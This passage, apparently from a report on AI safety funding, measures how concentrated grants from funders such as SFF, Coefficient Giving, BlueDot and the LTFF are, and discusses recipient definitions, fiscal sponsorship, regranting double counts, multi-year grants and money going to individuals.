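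The excess from Speculation Grants has a smaller effect. Seven recipients had already received more from these grants than the round later recommended for them, and they kept the full amount. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for instance, kept $235,000 instead of $85,000. None of the seven was in the top ten, so counting what they kept lowers the top-ten share to 37.1%.

### The 2026 Main Round

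The next round was almost twice as large. Manifund counts $63.13m across 115 grants to 114 organizations; AISafety Info, an educational website, received two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had estimated that it would give $14m to $28m, but its website lists expected payments of $63.64m. The mean grant rose to $549,000 and the median to $329,000.

The table gives the same measures for both years.

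| List | Recipients | Total | Top-ten share | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all recommendations | 88 | $34.3m | 37.7% | 0.51 | 235 | 43 |
| 2025, without six grants for other causes | 82 | $31.1m | 39.3% | 0.50 | 252 | 40 |
| 2025, without itemized matching pledges | 87 | $24.9m | 40.3% | 0.53 | 262 | 38 |
| 2026 Main Round, each grant counted separately | 115 | $63.1m | 35.2% | 0.55 | 204 | 49 |

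The 2026 round was less concentrated than the 2025 round by top-ten share and HHI, but more unequal by the Gini, which rose from 0.51 to 0.55. Very small grants explain almost all of this disagreement. The 2026 round had 11 grants under $30,000, compared with two in 2025. Those 11 totaled $156,000, a quarter of one percent of the round, and included $5,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality and $4,000 for a project called Viva City Galactic. Excluding grants under $30,000 makes the Gini 0.50 in both years and changes each year's HHI by about one point or less. The rise in the Gini is therefore not evidence that money shifted toward large recipients.

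The top recipients changed much more than the concentration measures did. Lightcone Infrastructure came first in 2026 with $3.68m, followed by Oath Technologies with $2.98m and Atlas Computing with $2.78m. Only Lightcone and Palisade were in the top ten in both years. MIRI, third in 2025, had no general grant of its own in 2026. A recipient's rank in one round is therefore a poor guide to its rank in the next, and a single year's measures can make the field look more stable than it is.

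Part of the spread in 2026 came from having two funders. Tallinn supplied $34.10m and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03m. The ten largest recipients got 42% of Tallinn's money and 47% of Moskovitz's, and no organization was in both top tens. Tallinn gave the most to Oath Technologies, METR and Atlas Computing, and Moskovitz to Lightcone, the Effective Institutions Project and the AI Alignment Foundation. Taken separately, each funder's grants were more concentrated than either the combined round or the 2025 round.

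The comparison has limits. Matching pledges fell from 28% of the money to 14%, so more of the 2026 total is unconditional. The 2026 list also has more work outside AI safety, including $1.36m for the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and $250,000 for advocacy of self-governing jurisdictions. About half of the 2026 money, $31.22m, came through the Freedom Track, for which SFF had planned only $2m to $4m and three Recommenders. Because so few people directed so much of the money, a change of Recommenders could considerably alter the next round's distribution.

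## How does the result change with who is counted as the recipient?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list has 88 entries but only 66 receiving charities. Lightcone Infrastructure is the receiving charity for five entries. Its own grant of $1.31m makes it the fifth-largest recipient in the round, but it becomes the largest, with $2.51m, if the other four entries also count as Lightcone's.

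"Recipient" can mean at least four things. The named recipient is the project, person or organization the money is for, such as the researcher John Wentworth. The receiving charity is the legal entity that gets the payment, which for Wentworth's grant was Lightcone. A third option is to count parent and sister organizations, which are separate legal entities that the same people control, as one recipient. The final user is whoever spends the money after any regranting, including people who receive stipends from a funded program.

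### Regrouping the 2025 round

To regroup the round, we add up all the lines that share a receiving charity. Only one grant needs special treatment. SFF split the $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program equally between MIRI and Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. The ten largest receiving charities are then:

| Receiving charity | Total | Share | Part of the total that is for other projects |
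|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2.51m | 7.3% | $1.20m (AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, John Wentworth, David Lorell) |
| SecureBio | $2.25m | 6.6% | $1.50m (SecureDNA) |
| AI Futures Project | $2.04m | 5.9% | – |
| MIRI | $1.90m | 5.5% | $0.30m (half of Eisenstat) |
| The Hack Foundation | $1.78m | 5.2% | $1.78m (AI Policy Institute, Meaning Alignment Institute) |
| Ashgro | $1.61m | 4.7% | $1.61m (seven projects, including half of Eisenstat) |
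| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $1.23m | 3.6% | $1.09m (Oxford China Policy Lab, ILINA Program) |
| Palisade Research | $1.13m | 3.3% | – |
| Rethink Priorities | $1.09m | 3.2% | $0.90m (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for AI Security and Access) |
| RAND | $1.02m | 3.0% | – |

These ten charities together receive $16.57m, which raises the top-ten share from 37.7% to 48.3%. The HHI rises from 235 to 334, the effective number of recipients falls from 43 to 30, and the Gini rises from 0.51 to 0.54. About half of the money the ten charities receive is for other people's projects. PIBBSS, FAR AI and the Tarbell Center drop out of the top ten without losing any money, and PIBBSS misses tenth place by $8,000.

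Changing who is counted as the recipient added 99 points to the HHI, more than the other choices tested on the same round. Leaving out six grants for other causes added 17 points, and leaving out matching pledges added 27.

It is easy to see where those points come from. Merging two recipients with percentage shares a and b changes the HHI by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

SecureDNA has 4.37% of the money and SecureBio 2.20%, so merging them adds 2 × 4.37 × 2.20, or about 19 points. Merging Lightcone's five lines adds 36, and combining Ashgro's projects and dividing the Eisenstat grant together add 24. All the other mergers add 20 in total. The first three decisions account for four-fifths of the increase, and a reader who disagrees with one can subtract its points from the result.

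### What a fiscal sponsor controls

Fiscal sponsorship explains most of the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) can't recommend money to individuals unless they have a sponsor, and many small teams also use one. In the 2025 round, about 30 of the 88 lines, worth roughly $11m, were for projects that received the money through another charity.

Whether to count the sponsor as the recipient depends on what the sponsor controls. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two most common arrangements. In comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), the project becomes a program of the sponsor, which employs the staff, owns the assets, takes on the legal liabilities and has the final say over operations. In a pre-approved grant relationship (Model C), the project remains separate and manages its own activities. The sponsor accepts donations for the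 project and passes them on under a grant agreement.

Even under Model C, a sponsor can't legally just pass the money on to the project. A 1968 ruling by the US Internal Revenue Service, *Rev. Rul. 68-489*, allows a charity to fund organizations that aren't tax-exempt if it keeps control and discretion over how the money is used. Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* therefore treats the sponsor as the grantee in both models, but notes that many funders list the project instead.

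In practice, the project's leaders usually decide what work to do. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide by a member of the Rethink Priorities team that sells sponsorship services, describes sponsors that set rules for spending, hiring and travel while project leaders run the programs. The project pays the sponsor a fee and usually receives none of the sponsor's own money.

Ashgro is the sixth-largest recipient by legal entity, but at its typical fee it would keep less money for its own operations than most recipients on SFF's list got. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, it generally uses Model A, so a sponsored project legally becomes Ashgro's and the project's leader becomes an Ashgro employee. The fee is typically 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, which would be about $80,000 to $160,000 on $1.61m.

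A fiscal sponsor can also appear in the records when its own work gets no money. Convergence Analysis does its own AI safety research and also acts as the receiving charity for outside teams, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. One of those teams, Modeling Cooperation, got $66,000 in SFF's 2025 round. Grouping grants by charity credits that money to Convergence Analysis, although the round lists no grant for its own work.

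The 37.7% top-ten share, which counts named recipients, is the better measure of whether a funder backs many teams or only a few. SFF's Recommenders evaluated the projects under Ashgro separately, and sharing a payroll doesn't make those projects one research program.

The receiving charity is the better unit for measuring how much of the field depends on a few legal entities. Under Model A, a sponsor's financial trouble can threaten the assets of all its projects, and a lawsuit over one project can harm the others. A serious problem at Ashgro could affect seven projects from this round, even though none of them got more than $593,000. SFF doesn't publish which model each sponsor uses, so the 48.3% share shows possible exposure rather than measured risk.

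Neither figure alone shows that funders prefer large organizations. Sponsors exist largely because small projects don't want to set up their own charities, so a funder that supports more small projects can make grant money more concentrated among legal entities.

### Sister organizations and teams inside institutions

Grouping by receiving charity can also separate organizations that belong together. SFF recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby much more than ordinary charities can. The two are therefore separate legal entities, and the table of 66 lists them separately.

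American tax rules offer a test for such cases. One nonprofit is the parent of another if it can appoint or replace a majority of the other's board, and two nonprofits are sisters if the same people make up a majority of both boards. Charities report these relationships to the IRS on Schedule R of Form 990, so an analyst doesn't have to guess from a shared name.

If the two Center for AI Safety organizations count as one, they have $1.06m and rank seventh among the named recipients, and Tarbell drops out of the top ten. The middle row of the table below shows the result when they are merged, along with two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network and two teams within Rethink Priorities, each pair counted as one recipient.

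| Unit | Recipients | Top-ten share | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each line of SFF's list | 88 | 37.7% | 0.51 | 235 | 43 |
| Organization, with sponsored projects kept separate | 85 | 38.6% | 0.50 | 239 | 42 |
| Receiving charity | 66 | 48.3% | 0.54 | 334 | 30 |

The middle row is probably closest to what most people mean by a recipient, and its result barely differs from that of the original list. SecureBio and SecureDNA are the hardest case because they share a receiving charity, but the list doesn't show whether the same people run both. Treating them as one organization would add another 19 points to the HHI of 239.

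Universities and large research institutes raise a similar problem. SFF's 2025 list includes $170,000 for Angelina Wang's lab at Cornell, $101,000 for a language-processing group at the University of Toronto and $1.02m for one center at RAND. Each grant's stated purpose is to support the team, so crediting the whole institution would exaggerate what the institution can do with the money. No university appears twice as a receiving charity in this round, so the choice doesn't change the measures. But in a database covering many funders and years, crediting the institution could combine a dozen unrelated labs into one very large recipient.

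### Matching names

After choosing a unit, an analyst still has to find all the records that belong to it, and comparing names isn't enough. The receiving charity for the AI & Democracy Foundation is "Thoughtful Tech Project, Inc.", which shares no word with the foundation's name. PIBBSS appears under its full name, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, while its receiving charity is listed as "Principles of Intelligence". David Lorell's surname is spelled with one "r" in one column of his row and two in another.

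Similar names can also belong to different organizations. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) are separate recipients, though their abbreviations differ by only one letter. The receiving charity is BERI for the Oxford China Policy Lab and a University of Oxford trust for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A program that merges every name containing "Lightcone" would combine Lightcone Infrastructure with Lightcone Commons, whose grants go to other people.

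Names and sponsors also change over time. SFF warns that after publishing a recommendation, it may update the fiscal sponsor listed for it. Some projects leave their sponsor and set up their own charity, so the same team then appears in the records as a new legal entity. Lightcone was once a sponsored project of the Center for Applied Rationality.

Whether to count merged organizations as one recipient also depends on the date the measure covers. Timaeus received $276,000 in SFF's 2025 round and later merged with Resolution. It is a separate recipient in a measure of that round, but it makes sense to add its grants to Resolution's when measuring who had received the most money by the end of 2026.

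### Money that passes through several funders

Fiscal sponsorship affects who is counted as a grant's recipient. Regranting can also lead an analyst to count the same money twice, once as a payment to the regrantor and again as the regrantor's own grants. This risk grows with each funder's grant list the analyst adds, and Manifund's Trace merges the lists of several funders that have funded one another.

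Suppose a funder gives $4m to a laboratory and $6m to a regrantor, which passes on all of it in sixty grants of $100,000.

| Records counted | Total | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's two grants | $10m | 60% | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| The laboratory's grant and the sixty small grants | $10m | 40% | 1,660 | 6.0 |
| All 62 records | $16m | 37.5% | 2,055 | 4.9 |

The last row is wrong because there was never $16m. The other two rows are correct: the first describes the funder's own decisions, and the second describes where the money went.

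To measure the field by final recipient, an analyst should exclude transfers between funders and count the onward grants. For Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, this means subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total and leaving the LTFF's list unchanged. This works well over several years because passing on money was the LTFF's whole purpose. It is less exact for a single year, since the LTFF might have received money in December and granted it the following spring.

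BlueDot is harder to account for because it runs training courses as well as making grants. Removing Coefficient's $25.6m grant would leave out the money for BlueDot's own work, while keeping all of it could count up to $9.15m of BlueDot's grants twice. It is better to subtract only the part that BlueDot passed on. If all $9.15m came from that grant, BlueDot's own part is $16.45m, and if none did, it is the full $25.6m. The records don't show which figure is closer, because BlueDot had other money it could have used for grants. It has raised $71m in total, and Coefficient gave it another grant when BlueDot took over a program of career grants.

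Some grant money passes through a longer chain of funders. When the LTFF closed, it put about $2m into the first round of Lightcone Commons and set aside about $0.9m for its successor. Any part of this money that originally came from Open Philanthropy could appear in three funders' records.

Manifund doesn't expect counting some money more than once to change much about the overall picture of how much each funder gives. That is reasonable for totals, because $9m is small next to Coefficient's budget. But the number of recipients or the Gini index can change a lot, since BlueDot alone made more than five times as many grants as Coefficient's two funds listed for 2025.

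Duplicates can also occur without regranting. SFF recommends grants but doesn't pay them, and the payment may come from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts. The same grant could therefore appear in SFF's table as money from Tallinn for Wentworth's research, and in a tax filing as money from another charity to Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. The two records would look unrelated because the payer and recipient both differ. One of SFF's older tables also shows amounts from Lightspeed Grants, another program Tallinn funded, next to SFF's own, so adding a separate Lightspeed list would count those grants twice.

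### A matching procedure

The following steps avoid most of these errors:

1. Choose the unit before calculating anything. Use named recipients to study funders' choices, receiving charities to study dependence on legal entities, and final users to study who ultimately gets the money.
2. Keep the funder's original wording, and add separate columns for the project, the receiving charity and any parent organization.
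3. Match legal entities by registration number where there is one, such as the employer identification number on Form 990. Keep a dated list of former names, mergers and changes of sponsor.
4. Check the largest recipients by hand. When *Announcing Trace* appeared, the database had more than 1,800 recipients, which make about 1.6 million possible pairs, but the fifty largest make only 1,225. Because a merger changes the HHI by 2ab, a mistake between two tiny recipients hardly matters to it.
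5. Look for duplicate payments by comparing amounts and dates as well as names.
6. Mark every recipient that makes grants of its own, and subtract what it passed on if the onward grants are also in the data.
7. Calculate the measures for both named recipients and receiving charities, and publish the list of mergers with the results so that others can undo the ones they disagree with.

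## How much of the money goes to large grants and large organizations?

Large grants are a minority but account for most of the money, especially at Coefficient. Estimates last updated in January 2025 put the median AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, at about $257,000 and the mean at $1.67m. SFF's median was $100,000 and its mean $274,000, while the LTFF's median was $25,000. Coefficient's giving has grown so much since then that these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful because its newer totals don't include a median.

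### What the gap between mean and median implies

If the median grant is $257,000, half of the grants are no larger than that. The smaller half therefore averages at most $257,000, while all the grants together average $1.67m. This limits how much of the money the smaller half can have received:

largest possible share = median / (2 × mean) = 0.257 / 3.34 = 7.7%

At least 92% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to the larger half of its grants.

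We can estimate more if we assume a shape for the list. Suppose that grant sizes are lognormal, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Incomes and company sizes often look roughly like this. The spread of the logarithms, σ, then depends only on the ratio of the mean to the median:

σ = √(2 ln(mean / median))

For Open Philanthropy, σ is 1.93. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The Gini coefficient and the share of the money in grants larger than some amount t are then:

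G = 2Φ(σ / √2) − 1

share above t = Φ(σ − ln(t / median) / σ)

The table applies these formulas to four lists. The LTFF's mean comes from its public grants database.

| List | Median | Mean | Most the smaller half can have | Estimated Gini | Estimated share in grants over $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety, older estimates | $257,000 | $1.67m | 8% | 0.83 | 89% |
| SFF, AI safety, older estimates | $100,000 | $274,000 | 18% | 0.68 | 42% |
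| LTFF | $25,000 | $44,000 | 28% | 0.55 | under 1% |
| SFF 2025 round, all causes | $240,000 | $390,000 | 31% | 0.51 | 32% |

SFF's 2025 round is a good check on the method because all 88 amounts are public. Its actual Gini is 0.51, and eight grants of more than $1m make up 33% of the money, both very close to the estimates. The estimates may be less accurate for Open Philanthropy, whose grants varied much more in size. Even so, well over half of its AI safety money probably went to grants of more than $1m.

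These figures are for individual grants, so an organization that received five grants appears five times. Combining each organization's grants would probably make Open Philanthropy's money look even more concentrated.

Five neighboring entries from mid-2025 in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Open Philanthropy's list of its AI grants, show the same pattern on a small scale. The amounts are $59,400, $100,000, $140,382, $461,069 and $1,557,000. The largest grant, for the operating expenses of the research group Timaeus, is two-thirds of the total, and the mean of $464,000 is more than three times the median.

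### A hand count of technical grants

Measuring how the money is divided within technical research requires deciding which grants are technical. Thomas Barnes did this by hand in 2024 for *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. He downloaded Open Philanthropy's grant list, kept the grants filed under risks from advanced AI, removed the policy grants and sorted the rest by research area. The work took a few hours. He judged most grants by name alone and warned that there were definitely errors.

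Barnes found $28m in technical grants for 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Most of those grants came from a single request for proposals. Excluding evaluations, technical funding fell from $62.1m in 2022 to $43.4m in 2023 and was projected to fall to $10.8m in 2024, 83% below its 2022 level.

The projection is the weakest part. Grants other than evaluations make up about $9m of the $28m, and the projection adds only about a fifth to that for the rest of the year. This funder's grants are so uneven that a single $10m grant in December would have nearly doubled the figure. Multi-year grants can also exaggerate a fall. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11m over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. A grant like that raises the total for the first year only, so funding appears to drop for the next four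 even if the center spends the same amount every year.

Barnes's total is also only a sixth of the $168m that Coefficient later reported committing in 2024. Much of the gap must exist because Coefficient's figure covers more kinds of work than the one grant category Barnes used. Some of the rest is probably grants that were published late or made after he counted. His count reasonably describes the technical grants visible at the time, but 68% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of Open Philanthropy's 2024 AI safety money that went to evaluations.

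Sorting errors matter in proportion to the size of the grant. If Barnes had put a $100,000 grant in the wrong group, no percentage would have changed by more than half a point, but a misplaced $5m grant would have moved 18% of the year's total. Anyone repeating the exercise can therefore safely sort the small grants by name, but would need to read about the largest ones in detail.

### Coefficient's grants in 2025 and 2026

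The 189 grants that Coefficient's AI fund lists for 2025 average $1.72m, almost the same as the older average of $1.67m. The older estimates covered about $336m, which at that average is roughly 200 grants over many years. The fund made nearly as many in 2025 alone. The two lists don't cover exactly the same work, but the comparison suggests that Coefficient initially grew by making more grants rather than larger ones.

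That changed in 2026. The 75 grants the fund had listed by November averaged $3.2m. Adding the three large grants Manifund found missing from the list raises the average to at least $6.2m. The average listed grant in Coefficient's fund for broader catastrophic risks also rose, from $2.0m to $3.6m.

Publication delays might explain part of this, if large grants appear in the database sooner than small ones. But Coefficient Giving describes the larger grants as a deliberate policy. Most of the grants over $20m it has ever made for global catastrophic risks were made in 2026. Its staff now encourage the strongest grantees to plan for bigger budgets, including more computing power and higher salaries. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved the $10m for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

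Coefficient still makes small grants, and its grants range from $12,000 to $160m, according to Manifund. Other funders make almost entirely small grants. The average grant is about $7,200 at BlueDot and $15,000 in Manifund's regranting program. The 1,276 grants that BlueDot had made by November 2026 total less than 6% of Coefficient's largest grant.

### Resolution and Redwood

Resolution, the recipient of the $160m grant, is led by Geoffrey Irving and uses AI to speed up research on mathematically rigorous alignment. According to its July 2026 announcement, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m of the grant is a base amount, and the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The announcement doesn't include a timeline for spending the money.

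Resolution is the named recipient of the $160m, but some of the money will go to others. The base amount includes a small regranting budget for outside research and for shared services that the field relies on. Resolution also plans to buy a lot of computing power, including access to AI models and graphics processors for experiments, so part of the grant will become revenue for technology companies. The grant will therefore support fewer salaries than its size suggests.

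Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, the lab known for its work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) states in a headline that Redwood runs on a $36m grant. The $36m is most likely one year's share of a grant of about $72m. If so, the full amount of more than $70m belongs in a list of commitments, while about $36m is the right figure for Redwood's annual income from Coefficient.

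### How much one missing grant matters

Coefficient's list for 2026 totals $240.6m but omits Resolution's $160m. Including it raises the total to $400.6m, of which Resolution has 40%. That share alone contributes almost 1,600 points to the HHI. If only the $108m base is counted, Resolution has 31% of the total and contributes 960 points.

We can calculate the new HHI without access to the individual grants. If a list has total T and index H, and we add a grant of amount m to a recipient that isn't on it, then:

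new HHI = H × (T / (T + m))² + 10,000 × (m / (T + m))²

The first term shrinks the existing recipients' contributions, since each now has a smaller share, and the second adds the new recipient's contribution. For the full Resolution grant, the result is 0.36H + 1,595.

If the 75 listed grants were all the same size and went to 75 different recipients, their HHI would be 133 and the effective number of recipients would be 75. Adding Resolution would raise the HHI to 1,643 and cut the effective number to 6. The actual grants are less equal, so their effective number is below 75 even without Resolution. With Resolution included, it can't exceed 6.3, however the other money is divided. Counting only Resolution's base amount raises that limit to 10.4.

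The top-ten share is less sensitive, but it still changes a lot. If the ten largest recipients on the list had half the money and the tenth had $6m, adding Resolution would raise the top-ten share from 50% to 68%.

How large Resolution looks also depends on what we compare it with.

| What Resolution's grant is part of | Total | Resolution's share | Points in the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI fund list for 2026, plus the base amount only | $349m | 31% | 960 |
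| The same list, plus the whole grant | $401m | 40% | 1,595 |
| The same list, plus Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute | $481m | 33% | 1,108 |
| Coefficient's expected AI safety commitments for 2026 | $1bn | 16% | 256 |
| Expected 2026 giving by all the main funders | $1.85bn | 9% | 75 |

The 40% figure is calculated correctly but describes 2026 poorly, because the list lacks other large grants too. Coefficient's expected total of $1bn is a better comparison, though it is a forecast. By that measure, Resolution would receive about a sixth of the largest funder's money, nearly three times the largest recipient's share of SFF's 2025 round.

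### Spreading grants over several years

Many of the largest grants last two or three years, but databases usually record the whole amount at the date of the decision. Longterm Wiki (2026), for instance, copies Coefficient's record of its $28,675,000 grant to FAR AI for technical research and fieldbuilding. The entry is dated September 2025, leaves the grant period field blank, and gives the three-year period only in the description. The entry for a $10m gift to RAND, for work on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has the same problem. A program that reads only amounts and dates will assign all $38.7m to 2025.

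Counting a multi-year grant in full in the year it is awarded can make a stable field look concentrated. If nine laboratories each spend $10m a year, and the funder renews three of them each year with three-year grants of $30m, the list for any one year shows $90m going to three recipients, with an HHI of 3,333. Spending in that year is also $90m, but it is spread equally over nine laboratories, with an HHI of 1,111. The Gini is zero in both cases, so it does not reflect the difference.

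Here are six of Coefficient's recent grants, divided equally over their stated periods:

| Recipient | Year of record or announcement | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 2026 | $160m | not stated | – |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | over $70m | 2 years | $35m |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68m | 3 years | $22.7m |
| FAR AI | 2025 | $28.7m | 3 years | $9.6m |
| BlueDot Impact | 2025 | $25.6m | 3 years | $8.5m |
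| RAND | 2025 | $10m | 3 years | $3.3m |

If we count each grant in the year it was decided, only Resolution, Redwood and Epoch appear in 2026. Resolution has 54% of their total, the HHI is 3,955 and the effective number of recipients is 2.5. If we instead spread each grant equally over its term, assume that Resolution's lasts three years, and count a full year's share for every recipient in 2026, all six appear. Resolution's share is then 40%, the HHI falls to 2,713 and the effective number of recipients rises to 3.7.

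This result depends heavily on the period of Resolution's grant, which is not stated. The grant would be half of the six recipients' money for 2026 if spread over two years, and 29% if spread over five. Equal yearly shares are also a simplification, because an organization that is still hiring will spend less in its first year than in its last, and the conditional $52m may arrive late or not at all.

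The full commitment works for studying what a funder decided in a given year, since a three-year grant is a larger bet than a one-year grant. The amount spread over the grant's years is better for comparing how much work organizations can do at the same time. SFF's grants usually carry no stated period, so comparing them with Coefficient's three-year commitments as if both paid for one year would be misleading. FAR AI's $919,000 from SFF's 2025 round is 3% of its Coefficient grant, but almost 10% of one year's share of that grant.

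### Large grants and large organizations

Large grants don't always go to large organizations. Of the five recipients in the Open Philanthropy rows, the University of California, Berkeley has by far the largest annual budget, but it received one of the smallest grants, $100,000 for a training course in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Resolution, a new organization with no budget from the previous year, received 1,600 times as much.

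By contrast, a very small grant can be large relative to its recipient's budget. Manifund reports that its regrantors gave $38,000 in 2023 and 2024 to ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology that was then a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year. The grant was more than ChinaTalk's annual budget, but it would be a tiny share of the total in a database of the whole field. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff.

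A list of grants isn't enough to test the claim that AI safety money goes to large organizations. It shows how much of the funders' money each organization has received. Testing the claim also requires each organization's annual budget, which shows how large it is regardless of who funds it.

The first page of Form 990 gives an American charity's total revenue and total expenses. Expenses are the better measure of its budget because, under American accounting rules, a charity generally counts an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it. A three-year grant can therefore triple a charity's revenue for one year while its spending hardly changes. Conditional grants generally count as revenue only once the charity meets the conditions. Averaging expenses over two or three years would reduce the noise further.

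An analyst could then group recipients by their expenses in the year before each grant, for example under $1m, $1m to $10m and over $10m, and calculate each group's share of the money. The year before matters because the grant itself increases the recipient's expenses. If we measured Resolution after it had spent its first $50m, we would count the $160m as money for a large organization, even though the grant was what made it large.

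The filings have large gaps, however. Public universities generally don't file Form 990, nor do most organizations outside the United States. A project under comprehensive fiscal sponsorship appears only within its sponsor's totals. For a center at RAND or a lab at a university, the filing covers the whole institution, most of which has nothing to do with AI safety. New organizations have no earlier return, so they need their own category.

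Budget is also an imperfect guide to how many people an organization employs. In tax returns from a few years ago, Redwood's total expenses were 3.3 times its wages, while MIRI's were 1.6 times, so wages made up about twice as large a share of MIRI's spending. BlueDot has raised $71m in total, which makes it one of the field's larger recipients, but Manifund reports that it had only about 20 staff in October 2026. BlueDot expects to have around 50 a year later.

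Grant lists can also show how much an organization depends on one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's main supporters. If the total was only slightly more than $30m, Coefficient's $28.7m was about 95% of it. FAR.AI is a large recipient by any measure of grants, but its size depends almost entirely on whether Coefficient renews its funding.

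### Totals for the whole field

Databases that merge many funders and years give lower averages per grant. The launch totals in *Announcing Trace* work out to about $1.6m and 2.5 grants per recipient over all the years on record, so the average recipient's total was slightly less than one average AI grant from Coefficient in 2025.

Totals over many years favor older organizations. A group that received $1m a year for a decade has the same total as one that received a single $10m grant last month, although the new grant may pay for a much larger team today.

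In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665m, about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in all the years covered by the older estimates. This gift would make up 19% of a $3.5bn total, the size Trace had reached by November 2026, and add 361 points to the HHI. There are good reasons to leave it out of a measure of grants, because it works more like an endowment from which the institute funds its own work and other people's. But including it changes the results a lot, so an analyst has to report the choice.

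Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who writes as a critic of the field, has made the best-known outside attempt to map its money. Fortune (2025) describes her as documenting hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At that time she had counted more than $1bn. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

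Weiss-Blatt's critical purpose doesn't make her amounts wrong, and much of the underlying money is on the public record. But her argument is about donors, and money can be concentrated among donors without being concentrated among recipients. If four people gave $1bn to 300 groups in equal parts, for example, a few donors would have given all of it, but no group would have received more than another. The more groups Weiss-Blatt finds, the harder it is to argue from her map alone that only a few organizations benefit.

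Her October 2026 map totals nearly $3bn, but it combines money that donors have already given with money they are projected to give. The increase from $1bn therefore doesn't measure how much funding grew in a year. Anyone using the map to measure how concentrated funding is among recipients also has to exclude the projected money, since nobody has received it yet and the funders may not have decided who will.

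## How much goes to individuals rather than organizations?

Individuals may get most AI safety grants by number, but they probably get only a few percent of the money directly. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m by November 1, 2026, about $7,200 each, while Coefficient's AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3m for 2025. BlueDot made 87% of the grants in the two lists combined but gave less than 3% of the money.

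BlueDot made almost all its grants in 2026, so these lists cover different years. In the first ten months of 2026 alone, BlueDot made 1,249 grants and Coefficient's AI fund listed 75, which raises BlueDot's share of the grants to 94%. Its share of the money was 3.7%, or 1.9% counting the three large grants missing from Coefficient's list.

BlueDot's grants are an imperfect proxy for grants to individuals in AI safety, because they also pay for projects and events and cover biosecurity as well as AI. Manifund counts Career Transition Grants, which support people moving into the field full-time, separately from Rapid Grants, which pay for anything from living costs to travel and community events. The 95 career grants totaled $5.65m, and the 1,181 rapid grants totaled $3.50m. Individuals got 62% of BlueDot's money and 7% of its grants if only the career grants count as money for individuals,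 and 100% of both if all the rapid grants count too.

According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, people who find a full-time job during the grant return any unused money, so individuals probably keep a little less than they are awarded.

### Other sources of small grants

| Funder or program | Period | Grants | Total | Average | Who or what it funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot career transition grants | May to October 2026 | 95 | $5.65m | $59,000 | Individuals |
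| BlueDot rapid grants | April 2024 to October 2026 | 1,181 | $3.50m | $3,000 | Individuals, projects, events |
| LTFF | 2025 | 20 | $1.16m | $58,000 | Individuals and organizations |
| Manifund regranting | April 2025 to June 2026 | 146 | $2.0m | $14,000 | Individuals, charities, some companies |
| grantmaking.ai | 2026 round | 33 | $1.0m | $30,000 | Projects |
| Coefficient's AI fund | 2025 | 189 | $324.3m | $1.7m | Mostly organizations |

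If every grant in the first five rows went to an individual, individuals received 89% of the grants in the table and 3.9% of the money. If only the career transition grants count, plus 13 Manifund grants whose titles plainly describe one person's career, working time or travel, those shares fall to 6% and 1.7%. Individuals' share of the money is small either way, but their share of the grants depends almost entirely on how an analyst classifies BlueDot's rapid grants.

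Both calculations leave out any individuals on Coefficient's own list. If those individuals got 5% of its money, that would be $16m, more than the five smaller programs gave in total. The calculations also leave out Halcyon Futures, an incubator that offers career transition grants of up to $500,000. It reports supporting 200 career transitions but doesn't publish how much it gave. If each transition came with a grant and the average was $50,000, the total would be $10m.

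For years, individuals with early-stage projects could apply to the LTFF at any time without an introduction. EA Funds reports that the fund made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35m. The LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

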